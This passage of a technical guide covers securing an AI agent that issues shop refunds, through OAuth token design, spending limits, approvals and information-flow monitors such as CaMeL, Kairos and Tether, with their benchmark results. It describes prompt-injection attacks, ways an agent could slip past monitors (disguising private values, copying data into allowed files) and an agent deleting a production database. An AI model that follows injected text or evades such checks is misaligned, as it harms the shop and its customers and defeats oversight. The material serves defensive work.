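POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Authorization: Basic <the agent software's own credentials>

grant_type=client_credentials
&scope=read:4182 refund:9127 reply:4182
&resource=https://gateway.shop.example
```

The standard only recommends that the issuer restrict the token to the service named in the request. An issuer that ignores the parameter may return a token that also works at other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore requires clients to send the parameter whether or not the issuer supports it, and requires servers to reject tokens that weren't issued for them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that implementers still widely omit both the parameter and the server's check, although MCP has required the parameter since June 2025.

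A program may also name several services in one token request, which Campbell and colleagues discourage. Any service that receives the resulting token can use it at the others. Every scope also applies at every service, so a token with the scopes `read` and `refund` for both the order system and the payment system grants four combinations of scope and service, when the shop may have intended only two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids both problems.

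If the payment provider hosts many merchants at the same base address, the `resource` value should include the part of the address that identifies the shop, so that the token doesn't work on another merchant's account.

### Why a server must not pass on the token it received

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token from that service's authorization server. A gateway calling the payment system therefore can't forward the token it received from the agent, even though that would be the easiest approach. MCP calls this forbidden practice token passthrough.

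For complete mediation, the main problem with forwarding an agent's token is that it creates a way around the gateway. Forwarding works only if the payment system accepts the agent's token, so an agent that could reach the payment system could use the token there directly, and the gateway would never check the amount. If the agent's token works only at the gateway, the agent has no token that the payment system will accept.

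The Model Context Protocol gives further reasons to limit a token to the service it was issued for. A server may be unable to read a token issued for another service, so it can't tell which client is calling. The other service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also relay requests through a server that doesn't validate tokens, and an attacker who compromised one service could use the tokens it had received to access any other service that accepted them.

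The July 2026 revision of MCP is stricter about audiences than about lifetimes:

| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| The client names the intended server in every token request | The issuer keeps access tokens short-lived |
| The server accepts only tokens issued for it | The client asks only for the scopes it needs |
| The server never forwards the token it received | The server tells the client which scopes an operation needs |
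| The client keeps tokens out of web addresses, which often end up in logs | The issuer identifies itself when it sends the client an authorization response |
| The client checks the issuer's identity if the response includes it | |

Checking the issuer's identity stops an attacker who runs one authorization server from getting a client to hand over a code or token issued by another. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to make the issuer's part in this check compulsory.

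All of this applies only where an MCP server uses authorization, which is optional, and connects over HTTP.

The rules on scopes can also give an agent more access than it needs. If the server doesn't specify a scope when it first refuses a request, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When the client later needs another permission, it requests that one together with all the earlier ones, so its access grows during the task. This suits a general-purpose assistant, whose user can approve each addition. For ticket 4182, the shop knows in advance which scopes the agent needs, so its authorization server should refuse any others.

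### Exchanging one token for another

Forwarding a token does have one advantage, which is that the payment system learns who is behind the request. Token exchange keeps this advantage without the forwarding. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, or RFC 8693, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe how a service can trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service. The gateway's request for the decoded token above might look like this:

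```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Authorization: Basic <the gateway's own credentials>

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<a token that identifies the clerk>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<the token that the agent presented>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://payments.shop.example
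&scope=refund:9127
```

The gateway authenticates with its own credentials because otherwise anyone who stole one token could trade it for others. The authorization server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for this clerk, and issues a token for the payment system.

If the gateway left out the `actor_token`, the new token would identify only the clerk, and the payment system couldn't distinguish the agent's refund from one the clerk made in person. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Sending both tokens allows delegation, in which the agent keeps a separate identity. The shop needs delegation because it wants to hold the agent to tighter limits than the clerk.

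A chain of services can record earlier actors by nesting one `act` field inside another. But under the standard, a service may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields when deciding whether to allow access. If the authorization server listed the gateway as the current actor and put the agent one level down, the payment system couldn't use the agent's identity in that decision. The shop should therefore keep the agent as the current actor or put the ticket number in its own top-level field.

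Support for delegation is also uneven. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April 2026 draft, McGuinness writes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting party across token types.

The other weakness is that the two tokens have no lasting connection. Revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one, and the new one may expire later. The authorization server has to link them itself, for example by never letting the new token outlast the old.

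### Putting the amount in the token

The scope `refund:9127` doesn't mention £60. The shop could invent a scope such as `refund:9127:max6000`, but this would become unmanageable as it added currencies, cards and reasons. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell offer a structured alternative in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396. A program describes the access it wants in a parameter called `authorization_details`:

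```json
[{
  "type": "https://shop.example/refund",
  "locations": ["https://payments.shop.example"],
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "identifier": "9127",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "60.00"},
  "payee": "original-card"
}]
```

The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. If it approves the request, it makes the details available to the payment system, usually by copying them into the token. The payment system can then enforce the £60 limit even if it has no access to the ticket. An outside payment provider could apply the shop's limit this way if it supported the standard and defined a suitable type.

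However, every service defines its own types. The standard supplies a few common fields, such as `actions` and `locations`, but only the shop's systems would recognize `maxAmount` and `payee` above. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, points out that the standard also gives clients no description of the types a service supports.

There is also no standard way to compare two requests. When a program asks for a narrower token, the authorization server has to check whether the new request is narrower, which depends on what each field means. A smaller `maxAmount` reduces the agent's authority, but a smaller `minimumBalance` could increase it. The shop would have to write this comparison for each type.

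The token also can't record how much of the £60 the agent has used, so the payment system has to keep the running total.

### Making a stolen token useless

The tokens so far are bearer tokens, so a thief can present a copy to the right service and get everything it permits. Fett, Campbell and colleagues address this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449. The client creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client then sends a short proof signed with the private key:

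```json
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.shop.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1796378460,
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The signed proof contains a unique identifier, the HTTP method, the address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The payment system verifies the signature and confirms that the signing key is the one tied to the token. It then checks that the method, address and fingerprint match the request, and rejects a proof that is too old. It can also store each identifier and reject any proof that reuses one. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key.

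Fett and colleagues think this is a more robust defence against a service that misuses the tokens it receives than audience restrictions are, because many organizations have found those restrictions too cumbersome. The shop has few services, so it can use both.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the refund amount. HTTPS normally protects the body in transit, but the gap matters more for MCP than for most web services because every MCP message to a server is a POST to the same address. A proof made for `read_order` is therefore also valid for `refund_order`. An attacker who captured the token and one proof could attach them to a different call within the permitted time, unless the server records proof identifiers and rejects repeats.

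An attacker who can run code on the client can use the key without stealing it, since the client will sign whatever that code requests. The attacker can also create proofs with future timestamps and use them later elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them on another device to avoid the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server issued recently.

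Proof of possession protects against copying, but not against prompt injection. An agent that follows an instruction in the customer's complaint still holds the key legitimately, so the shop also needs to limit what the holder may do.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With the tokens described so far, the gateway has to contact the issuer each time it needs a narrower one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains a list of conditions called caveats, and the service allows a request only if all of them are met.

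The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The payment system starts with a secret key K and a random identifier, and calculates:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

It gives the gateway the identifier and s₀. To restrict the macaroon to one order, the gateway uses s₀ as the key for the next step, and then does the same for the amount:

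s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 9127")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 60")

The gateway gives the agent the identifier, the two caveats and s₂. When the agent makes a request, the payment system recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks the caveats against the request. If the agent deletes the £60 caveat, it needs s₁ to make the macaroon valid again, but it can't calculate s₁ from s₂. As Hacking, Distributed (2014) explains, this makes a caveat easy to add but impossible to remove. The agent could add "amount ≤ 600", but the earlier caveat would still apply, so the limit would remain £60.

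A caveat can also require fresh evidence from another party. For example, the gateway could add a caveat requiring confirmation from the ticket system, issued within the last minute, that ticket 4182 is still open. The agent would have to fetch that confirmation and present it with the macaroon.

A service usually gives a client limited access by relaying the client's requests or by having the target service issue a new credential. Birgisson and colleagues compare narrowing with these two methods. Narrowing avoids the delay and extra traffic of both, but no intermediary handles the requests. This is a disadvantage here because the shop wants its gateway to check them.

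Only the payment system can verify this kind of macaroon, because only it has K. The gateway must keep the broader macaroon away from the agent, since narrowing a copy leaves the original unchanged. A macaroon is still a bearer token unless a caveat ties it to a particular client. The main practical obstacle is probably the lack of a standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use macaroons. He also shows how to combine them with OAuth by using fields such as scope, audience and expiry as caveats. The token then expires at the earliest expiry time it contains.

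### How long a revoked token keeps working

A signed token stores the result of an authorization decision. At 10:00 the authorization server allowed the agent to refund order 9127, and the payment system relies on that decision until the token expires. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, because the token does not change if the shop closes the ticket or suspends the clerk at 10:01.

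Suppose the payment system checks tokens locally, using only the signature and the fields. The token lasts L seconds, and the payment system allows s seconds for differences between clocks. In the worst case, the shop revokes the agent's permission just after the issuer creates the token, which then works for another

L + s = 300 + 30 = 330 seconds.

An agent that makes two calls a second could make 660 calls in the 330 seconds, at most, that a token still works after revocation. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the token works for another L/2 + s = 180 seconds on average, long enough for 360 calls.

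| How the payment system checks | Longest time a revoked permission still works | Calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Locally, with a one-hour token | 3,630 seconds | 7,260 |
| Locally, with a 300-second token | 330 seconds | 660 |
| By asking the issuer, and reusing each answer for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 |
| By asking the issuer on every call | Almost none | Only calls already under way |

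The last two rows use token introspection, in which a service sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still active. Lodderstedt and colleagues show a response that also includes the amount and the payee. Checking on every call gives the most current decision, but it adds a network request and stops every refund when the issuer is down. Caching the answers reduces the load, but the service may accept a revoked token until the cached answer expires. The cache must also discard an answer when the token expires, or a 60-second cache could let the token be used for up to a minute too long.

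These figures assume that the issuer's records are current and that somebody has noticed the problem. If staff take two hours to discover that the agent is misbehaving, and the agent keeps obtaining new tokens, the 330 seconds start only after those two hours.

Token exchange can also lengthen the delay. Suppose a different authorization server handles the exchange and checks only whether the incoming token has expired. The gateway could exchange a revoked token at the last moment, after 330 seconds, and receive a new one that works for another 330. The total delay is then 660 seconds, enough time for 1,320 calls.

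A short lifetime limits how many times a token can be misused, but a single call can do serious damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database needed only one request, and a 300-second token with the same permissions would have allowed it. Scope matters more in such cases. If a token let the shop's agent refund £60 on any order, 660 calls could cost the shop £39,600. If the token is limited to order 9127 and the payment system tracks what it has already refunded, the shop can lose at most £60, however long the token lasts.

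### Refresh tokens

OAuth has a second kind of credential, the refresh token, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so the user doesn't have to log in again every few minutes. Refresh tokens tend to stay valid much longer than access tokens, which can undo the benefit of giving an access token a short lifetime.

Suppose the agent's access tokens last five minutes and its refresh token lasts 30 days. A thief who copies the refresh token, and can satisfy any other check the issuer makes, can obtain

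30 × 24 × 12 = 8,640

access tokens in a row. In practice the thief has 30 days of access.

A refresh token may also be broader than the access token that came with it. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user lets a program access a calendar and a contact list. The program requests an access token for the calendar alone, but the refresh token covers everything the user approved, and the program later uses it to get a token for the contacts. Narrowing the access token would therefore not limit an agent that could read the refresh token.

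The Model Context Protocol requires issuers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop. Rotation means that each use of a refresh token produces a replacement. If a thief and the real client both use the same token, the issuer can detect the reuse and cancel the grant. But if the agent has finished ticket 4182, it will never present its copy of the token, so the issuer has no reuse to detect and the thief can keep renewing access until the grant ends.

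The agent on ticket 4182 doesn't need a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say that issuers typically don't supply one in a token exchange unless a program has to keep working after the original credential expires.

### Whether the agent should hold a credential at all

The shop can give the agent a short-lived token for the payment system or keep the token at the gateway, which attaches it to each approved call. The second arrangement is called credential brokering, and Tuskira's and Snap's gateways both use it.

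| | Agent holds a short token | Gateway holds every credential for the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent's machine leaks its secrets | The thief can call the payment system until the token expires | The thief can only call the gateway, which applies the ticket's limits |
| If the shop revokes access | The token may work for another 330 seconds | The gateway can refuse the next call |
| If an attacker compromises the gateway | The tokens held by agents are not in its store | The attacker may get credentials for every service |
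| If the gateway is down | The agent can continue until its token expires | The agent stops |

Brokering is the better choice for refunds because the agent never holds a credential that the payment system accepts. The agent still needs a credential for the gateway, and a thief could steal it. But the thief couldn't use it to exceed the £60 limit or pay another card, and binding the credential to a key makes it harder to use once stolen.

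A short-lived token makes more sense where the gateway can't practically carry the traffic. An agent that uploads large video files might get a five-minute token for one folder and send the files directly to the storage service. The agent software should attach the token to requests without showing it to the model, because an injected instruction could otherwise get the model to copy the token into an email.

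It is hard to judge how many organizations follow any of this advice. Huang and colleagues' analysis of MCP servers measured how the servers check authorization, not how many keep long-lived keys or how many agents hold credentials directly.

### A payment credential with limits of its own

Stripe, a payment company, offers a credential called a shared payment token for agents that buy things. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* labels the feature a private preview. It describes the token as a limited reference to a stored payment method that never reveals the card number. The agent passes the token to the seller, who uses it to collect the payment.

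Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows the request that creates one. Its main limits are:

```
seller_details[network_business_profile]=<the seller>
usage_limits[currency]=usd
usage_limits[max_amount]=1000
usage_limits[expires_at]=1751587220
```

Stripe counts US dollars in cents, so the maximum is $10. In the matching record in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, the token expires 24 hours after its creation. The record also includes the amount the seller has collected so far and whether anyone has deactivated the token. A self-contained JWT can't record these later changes, because its contents are fixed when the issuer signs it.

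Shared payment tokens are for purchases, so they wouldn't help with the refund on ticket 4182. If the shop's agent also bought postage for replacement parcels, a token could limit it to paying one courier no more than the price of one label.

The limits protect the shop from a dishonest courier or a thief who copies the token, but not from whoever creates it, because the request to create a token uses the account's secret key and lets the caller choose the maximum. An agent with that key could create a token for $10,000. The shop's own code should make the request and take the seller and the amount from the shop's records.

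### Long tasks

Engineers often object that short-lived credentials break long tasks. An agent that spends eight hours investigating missing parcels would need 96 five-minute tokens, and any failed renewal could interrupt the work. A common response is to issue a token that lasts all day.

A long task needs continued access, but no single credential has to last as long as the task. The gateway or the agent software can request each new token automatically, and the authorization server can check each time that the investigation is still open and that the person who started it still has the right to run it. With a day-long token, the server makes those checks only once, when it issues the token. The renewal credential should stay with the component that requests new tokens, where neither the model nor the code it runs can read it.

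Brokering removes most of the problem for refunds, because the gateway can request a payment token after it has approved a call, use it immediately and discard it. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange of this kind in which the new token lasts 60 seconds. With that lifetime, the investigation can take hours or days without any payment token staying valid for more than a minute.

A token can expire after the payment system has made a refund but before the gateway receives the response. The gateway then has to retry with a new token, so each refund needs an identifier that stays the same across retries. The payment system can use it to recognize the repeated request and avoid refunding the customer twice. An operation such as a report that takes 40 minutes to run may also outlast its token. The usual solution is to check the token when the job starts and give the job its own narrow permission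 to finish. Revoking the token then won't stop the job, so somebody must be able to cancel it.

Short token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorization server. If it fails, agents with 300-second tokens will stop within 330 seconds, whereas agents with one-hour tokens might keep working through a brief outage. The shop can reasonably choose different lifetimes for different operations. A one-hour token for reading ticket 4182 exposes one customer's complaint for a little longer, which the shop might accept to keep the agent working during an outage. It has much less reason to issue one-hour tokens for refunds, since a customer whose parcel was lost can usually wait another hour for the money.

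## What a check on a single call can miss

Every control on ticket 4182 can work as designed on every call, and the shop can still get a result it meant to prevent. Here are three ways that could happen:

- The lost parcel was one of three in a £180 order, and the agent issues the £60 refund three times. Rule 2 permits each refund because it limits only the single amount. The payment system permits them too, because the customer did pay £180.
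- The agent reads order 9127, which contains a private note from the fraud team, and then quotes the note in its reply. It has permission to read the order and to write to this customer.
- A manager approves the refund in the morning. The courier finds the parcel and delivers it at noon, and the agent submits the approved refund in the afternoon.

To prevent these results, the shop needs to record earlier refunds and where the text in the reply came from, and to check the order again.

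### Limits on a total

To hold the refunds on ticket 4182 to £60 in total, the gateway has to track three amounts: the limit, what the shop has already refunded, and what is reserved for refunds still in progress. These amounts should be in durable storage, because a counter in memory returns to zero when the gateway crashes. Every copy of the gateway must use the same record. If the shop runs two copies with separate counters, the agent can refund £60 through each.

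Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the gateway would have to add the running total to the request's context. AWS has since released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

A correct record still isn't enough if two refund requests arrive together:

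| Step | First request | Second request | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of £0 | | £0 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of £0 | £0 |
| 3 | Passes the check and pays £60 | | £0 |
| 4 | | Passes the check and pays £60 | £0 |
| 5 | Writes a total of £60 | Writes a total of £60 | £60 |

The customer has received £120, and the record shows £60. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes the same fault in a request counter, where two requests both read 31 and both write 32. The remedy is an atomic operation, which checks and changes the number in one indivisible step:

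```sql
UPDATE refund_limits
SET reserved_pence = reserved_pence + 6000
WHERE ticket_id = 4182
  AND spent_pence + reserved_pence + 6000 <= limit_pence;
```

If two copies of this statement arrive together, the database makes the second wait for the first. By then nothing remains, so the second changes no row. The gateway forwards a refund only if its statement changed a row. It moves the amount from reserved to spent when the payment succeeds, and releases the reservation when the payment definitely fails. The reserved and spent amounts together therefore never exceed the limit.

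In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of race with agents that shared a budget for model usage. Three sub-agents had 60 units between them, and each call used 23. Without a lock, all three checked the budget before any of them recorded its usage, and they used 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, they never exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice. Khan also found the pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems compiled from public bug reports.

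Reservations can waste capacity when nobody knows in advance how much a call will use. Each sub-agent reserved 31 units in case its call ran long, so only one could proceed, although the budget had room for two calls. Splitting the budget was worse, because no sub-agent could start with its share of 20 units. A refund has an exact amount, so reserving that amount wastes nothing. But if the limit were split into £20 for each of three sub-agents, none could issue a £60 refund.

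The alternative is for sub-agents to share a budget. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attaches the budget to the chain of credentials that starts with the owner, so creating another sub-agent doesn't create another budget. Each further request for extra access uses more of the budget than the last, and refused requests count toward this increase. An agent stuck in a loop therefore exhausts the budget quickly.

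### Retries and unknown outcomes

If the payment system doesn't answer, the gateway can't tell whether the customer got the money. It can retry safely if the refund has an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard header for it:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.shop.example
Idempotency-Key: "ticket-4182-refund-1"
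```

The payment system stores each idempotency key with its result and returns that result if the key arrives again. It should refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount. It must also check and claim the key in one atomic step, or it could treat two simultaneous retries as new requests.

The gateway should create the key because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching to another tool. On ticket 4182, it might try two refunds of £30 or offer £60 of store credit, and neither would match the original key. The reservation still stops the two smaller refunds, and it stops the store credit if that tool draws on the same limit.

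For this to work, the gateway has to keep the reservation until the outcome is known. Releasing it early could allow a second payment, while keeping it forever could block a refund the customer is owed. The gateway can query the payment system for the outcome of the original request, and a member of staff can resolve the few cases where the query returns no answer.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

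An agent is dangerous when it has private data, reads text from people the shop doesn't trust, and can send information to outsiders. The untrusted text can contain an instruction to send out the private data, and the agent can follow it. Each of the three may be harmless without the others, so a check on one call can't detect the combination.

Ticket 4182 has all three. The customer writes the untrusted complaint and also receives the reply, so the recipient check approves the person who might want the fraud team's note. The simplest protection is to leave the note out of what `get_order` returns. But if the agent needs the note to decide whether to send a claim for review, the shop needs a rule about where the note may go after the agent has read it. The experiment by Dong and colleagues showed that an instruction won't reliably enforce that rule.

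Information-flow control applies such rules by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as programs use it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from parties who may not receive it, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require better evidence. The fraud note needs confidentiality protection, and the refund account needs integrity protection.

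### How CaMeL attaches permissions to values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It uses two models. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a program, without reading any untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but it can't call tools. For ticket 4182, with "settle this ticket" as the trusted request, the program might be:

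```python
ticket = read_ticket("4182")
order = get_order("9127")
reason = quarantined_model("lost, damaged or late?",
                           ticket.complaint)
refund_order("9127", 60, reason)
reply_to_customer(write_reply(order.status, reason))
```

An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may read it). Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

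| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `order.status` | Order system | Staff and this customer |
| `order.fraud_note` | Fraud team | Staff |
| A reply that uses both | Order system and fraud team | Staff |

When a program combines values *a* and *b*, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*a* combined with *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*).

The customer isn't allowed to read a reply that uses the fraud note, so the policy denies the call that would send it. An instruction in the complaint can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the complaint was read. But the instruction can still change a value. For example, the customer might use it to get the quarantined model to return "lost" for a parcel that was only late.

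Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original tests on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. Debenedetti and colleagues considered this attack outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

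### What later work disputes and improves

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One occurs when a program skips a step. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the fraud note is empty. When there is a note, the program skips the change and the interpreter leaves the variable marked as safe for the customer, even though "yes" now reveals that the note exists. Another gap occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs from ordinary code that doesn't track labels. A secret can influence which attempts fail, but the next attempt isn't labelled as depending on that secret.

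They also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 of 48 with each model. The fall is large for both, though the margins of error are as wide as about 27 percentage points. Some of the fall comes from tasks that ask the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which conflicts with any policy that stops such files from directing payments. The developers of another labelling system, who saw a similar fall, suggest asking the user to confirm such cases.

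Garby and colleagues' own system labels every value, including the conversation with the model, and carries the label through every step. They prove in Lean that protected inputs can't influence what an observer learns from the outputs, with a few stated exceptions. Their agent tests its program on simulated tools until the program works, which avoids untracked retries on real data. The agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

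That result depends partly on an exception called endorsement, by which the agent's program marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular purpose. Without it, the agent completed fewer tasks, but both successful attacks, which were again payments directed by a file, would have failed. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attack needed a step that the agent's program would never contain. Planning before reading untrusted text was generally enough to stop these attacks, even without labels.

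CaMeL also takes a lot of work to set up and run. *SPA* points out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it receives any, so it needs a full description of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add these descriptions to every tool in its tests. In *ToolFence*'s evaluation, CaMeL was significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

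*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss of useful work. *Agent libOS* (2026) checks data where it leaves the system instead of requiring a trusted plan, so it doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from redirecting the agent. The shop's task is predictable enough for a fixed plan, but the agent investigating lost parcels in Leeds would probably do better with the *Agent libOS* design.

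### Approving one exact call

A person's approval can fail in the same way as an automatic check if the call or the situation changes afterwards. Suppose refunds on ticket 4182 need a manager's consent. "Approved" on its own says nothing about the amount or the card, so the gateway should record exactly what the manager approved:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "a-731",
  "ticket": "4182",
  "tool": "refund_order",
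  "arguments": {"order_id": "9127", "amount_gbp": 60,
                "reason": "lost"},
  "payee": "original-card",
  "order_version": 12,
  "expires": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z"
}
```

The gateway then computes a digest of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes, and stores it with the manager's approval. When the agent submits the refund, the gateway rebuilds the record from the call and compares its digest with the stored one. A refund of £61 produces a different digest, so the gateway rejects it. The gateway has to write the fields in a fixed order and format, because two records with the same meaning but different spacing would also have different digests. It should accept each approval only once.

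The gateway should also write the text that the manager reads. If the agent wrote it, the screen could show a £60 refund while the digest covered a £600 one. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that binds a user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation.

The expiry time limits how old an approval can get, but the courier could deliver the parcel a minute after the manager approves the refund. The payment system therefore has to check again when it issues the refund. If the shop runs its order and payment systems on one database, a single transaction can confirm that the order is still at version 12, check the remaining limit and record the refund. With an outside payment provider, the gateway can only check immediately before sending the request, which leaves a short time in which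 the order or limit could change.

The version number should change only when something relevant to the refund changes, such as the delivery status or an earlier refund. If correcting a typo also invalidated approvals, managers would have to approve the same refund repeatedly and might stop reading the requests. For a similar reason, Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited approval.

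If the payment system collects refunds and sends them overnight, the shop should repeat the check when the batch runs. Revoking the agent's token won't cancel refunds already in the queue, but a delay like the one Railway applies to deletions gives staff time to cancel them in the payment system.

### Kairos: holding an effect until there is more evidence

A gateway sometimes can't judge a call until it has seen what the agent does next. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that follows an online guide and installs a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. When this hook runs, it tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. Many projects use hooks, so refusing all of them would block legitimate work.

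Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and intercepts its file operations and network requests, whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. For each effect, its policy asks three things in order:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Did the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

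If the last two answers are yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer and holds network requests at a proxy, giving the agent a stand-in response so it can continue. Before anything becomes irreversible, a person or a separate language model reviews the agent's actions so far and releases or refuses what Kairos has held. The reviewer can't override a refusal by the policy. The reviewer immediately decides on requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer.

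Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and Kairos's reviewer:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL, with policies on | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

A version of Kairos that refused every uncertain effect stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Holding and reviewing effects therefore let the agent complete more tasks with little or no measurable loss of security. When an attacker rewrote its injections after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved tasks that told the agent to follow a document.

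Kairos adds only a small delay, about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and 1.2 for each network request. Its reviewer increases the number of tokens the models process by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack, whereas CaMeL's developers reported needing nearly three times as many tokens. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the share that agents completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was holding.

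Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't include attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, so we can infer little about the three refunds from the results. The tests also sent simulated tool calls to Kairos through an adapter instead of running the agents in the virtual machine. Kairos recognizes trusted values by matching their text, ignoring spaces and capitalization. An agent that deliberately disguised a private value could get it past this check, although the agent's request would still have to go through Kairos.

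### Tether: labels that follow data between files

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report but not a list of the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list over it, and runs the same upload command again. A check on the command alone would have to allow both uploads or refuse both. Tether keeps its own record of how sensitive each file is. It allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report took on the server list's "sensitive" label when the list was copied over it.

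Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system, holding its network requests, and tracing its calls to the operating system. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. The policy engine is written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches the agent.

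They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model as the judge:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs whose every action Tether can trace. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other could be judged only by someone who understood the content, as when an agent made harmful changes to a file it was allowed to edit. Many of the rest used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not follow. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work. When they had another model attack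 Tether, the attacks succeeded in 40% of tasks at first and in none after two rounds of repairs.

A 4.7% rate of false alarms could be a burden. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. Some false alarms come from Tether's deliberately cautious tracing, which counts a search through all files as reading the secret ones, even if the agent never uses their contents. The tracing tool also slowed the experiments significantly, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

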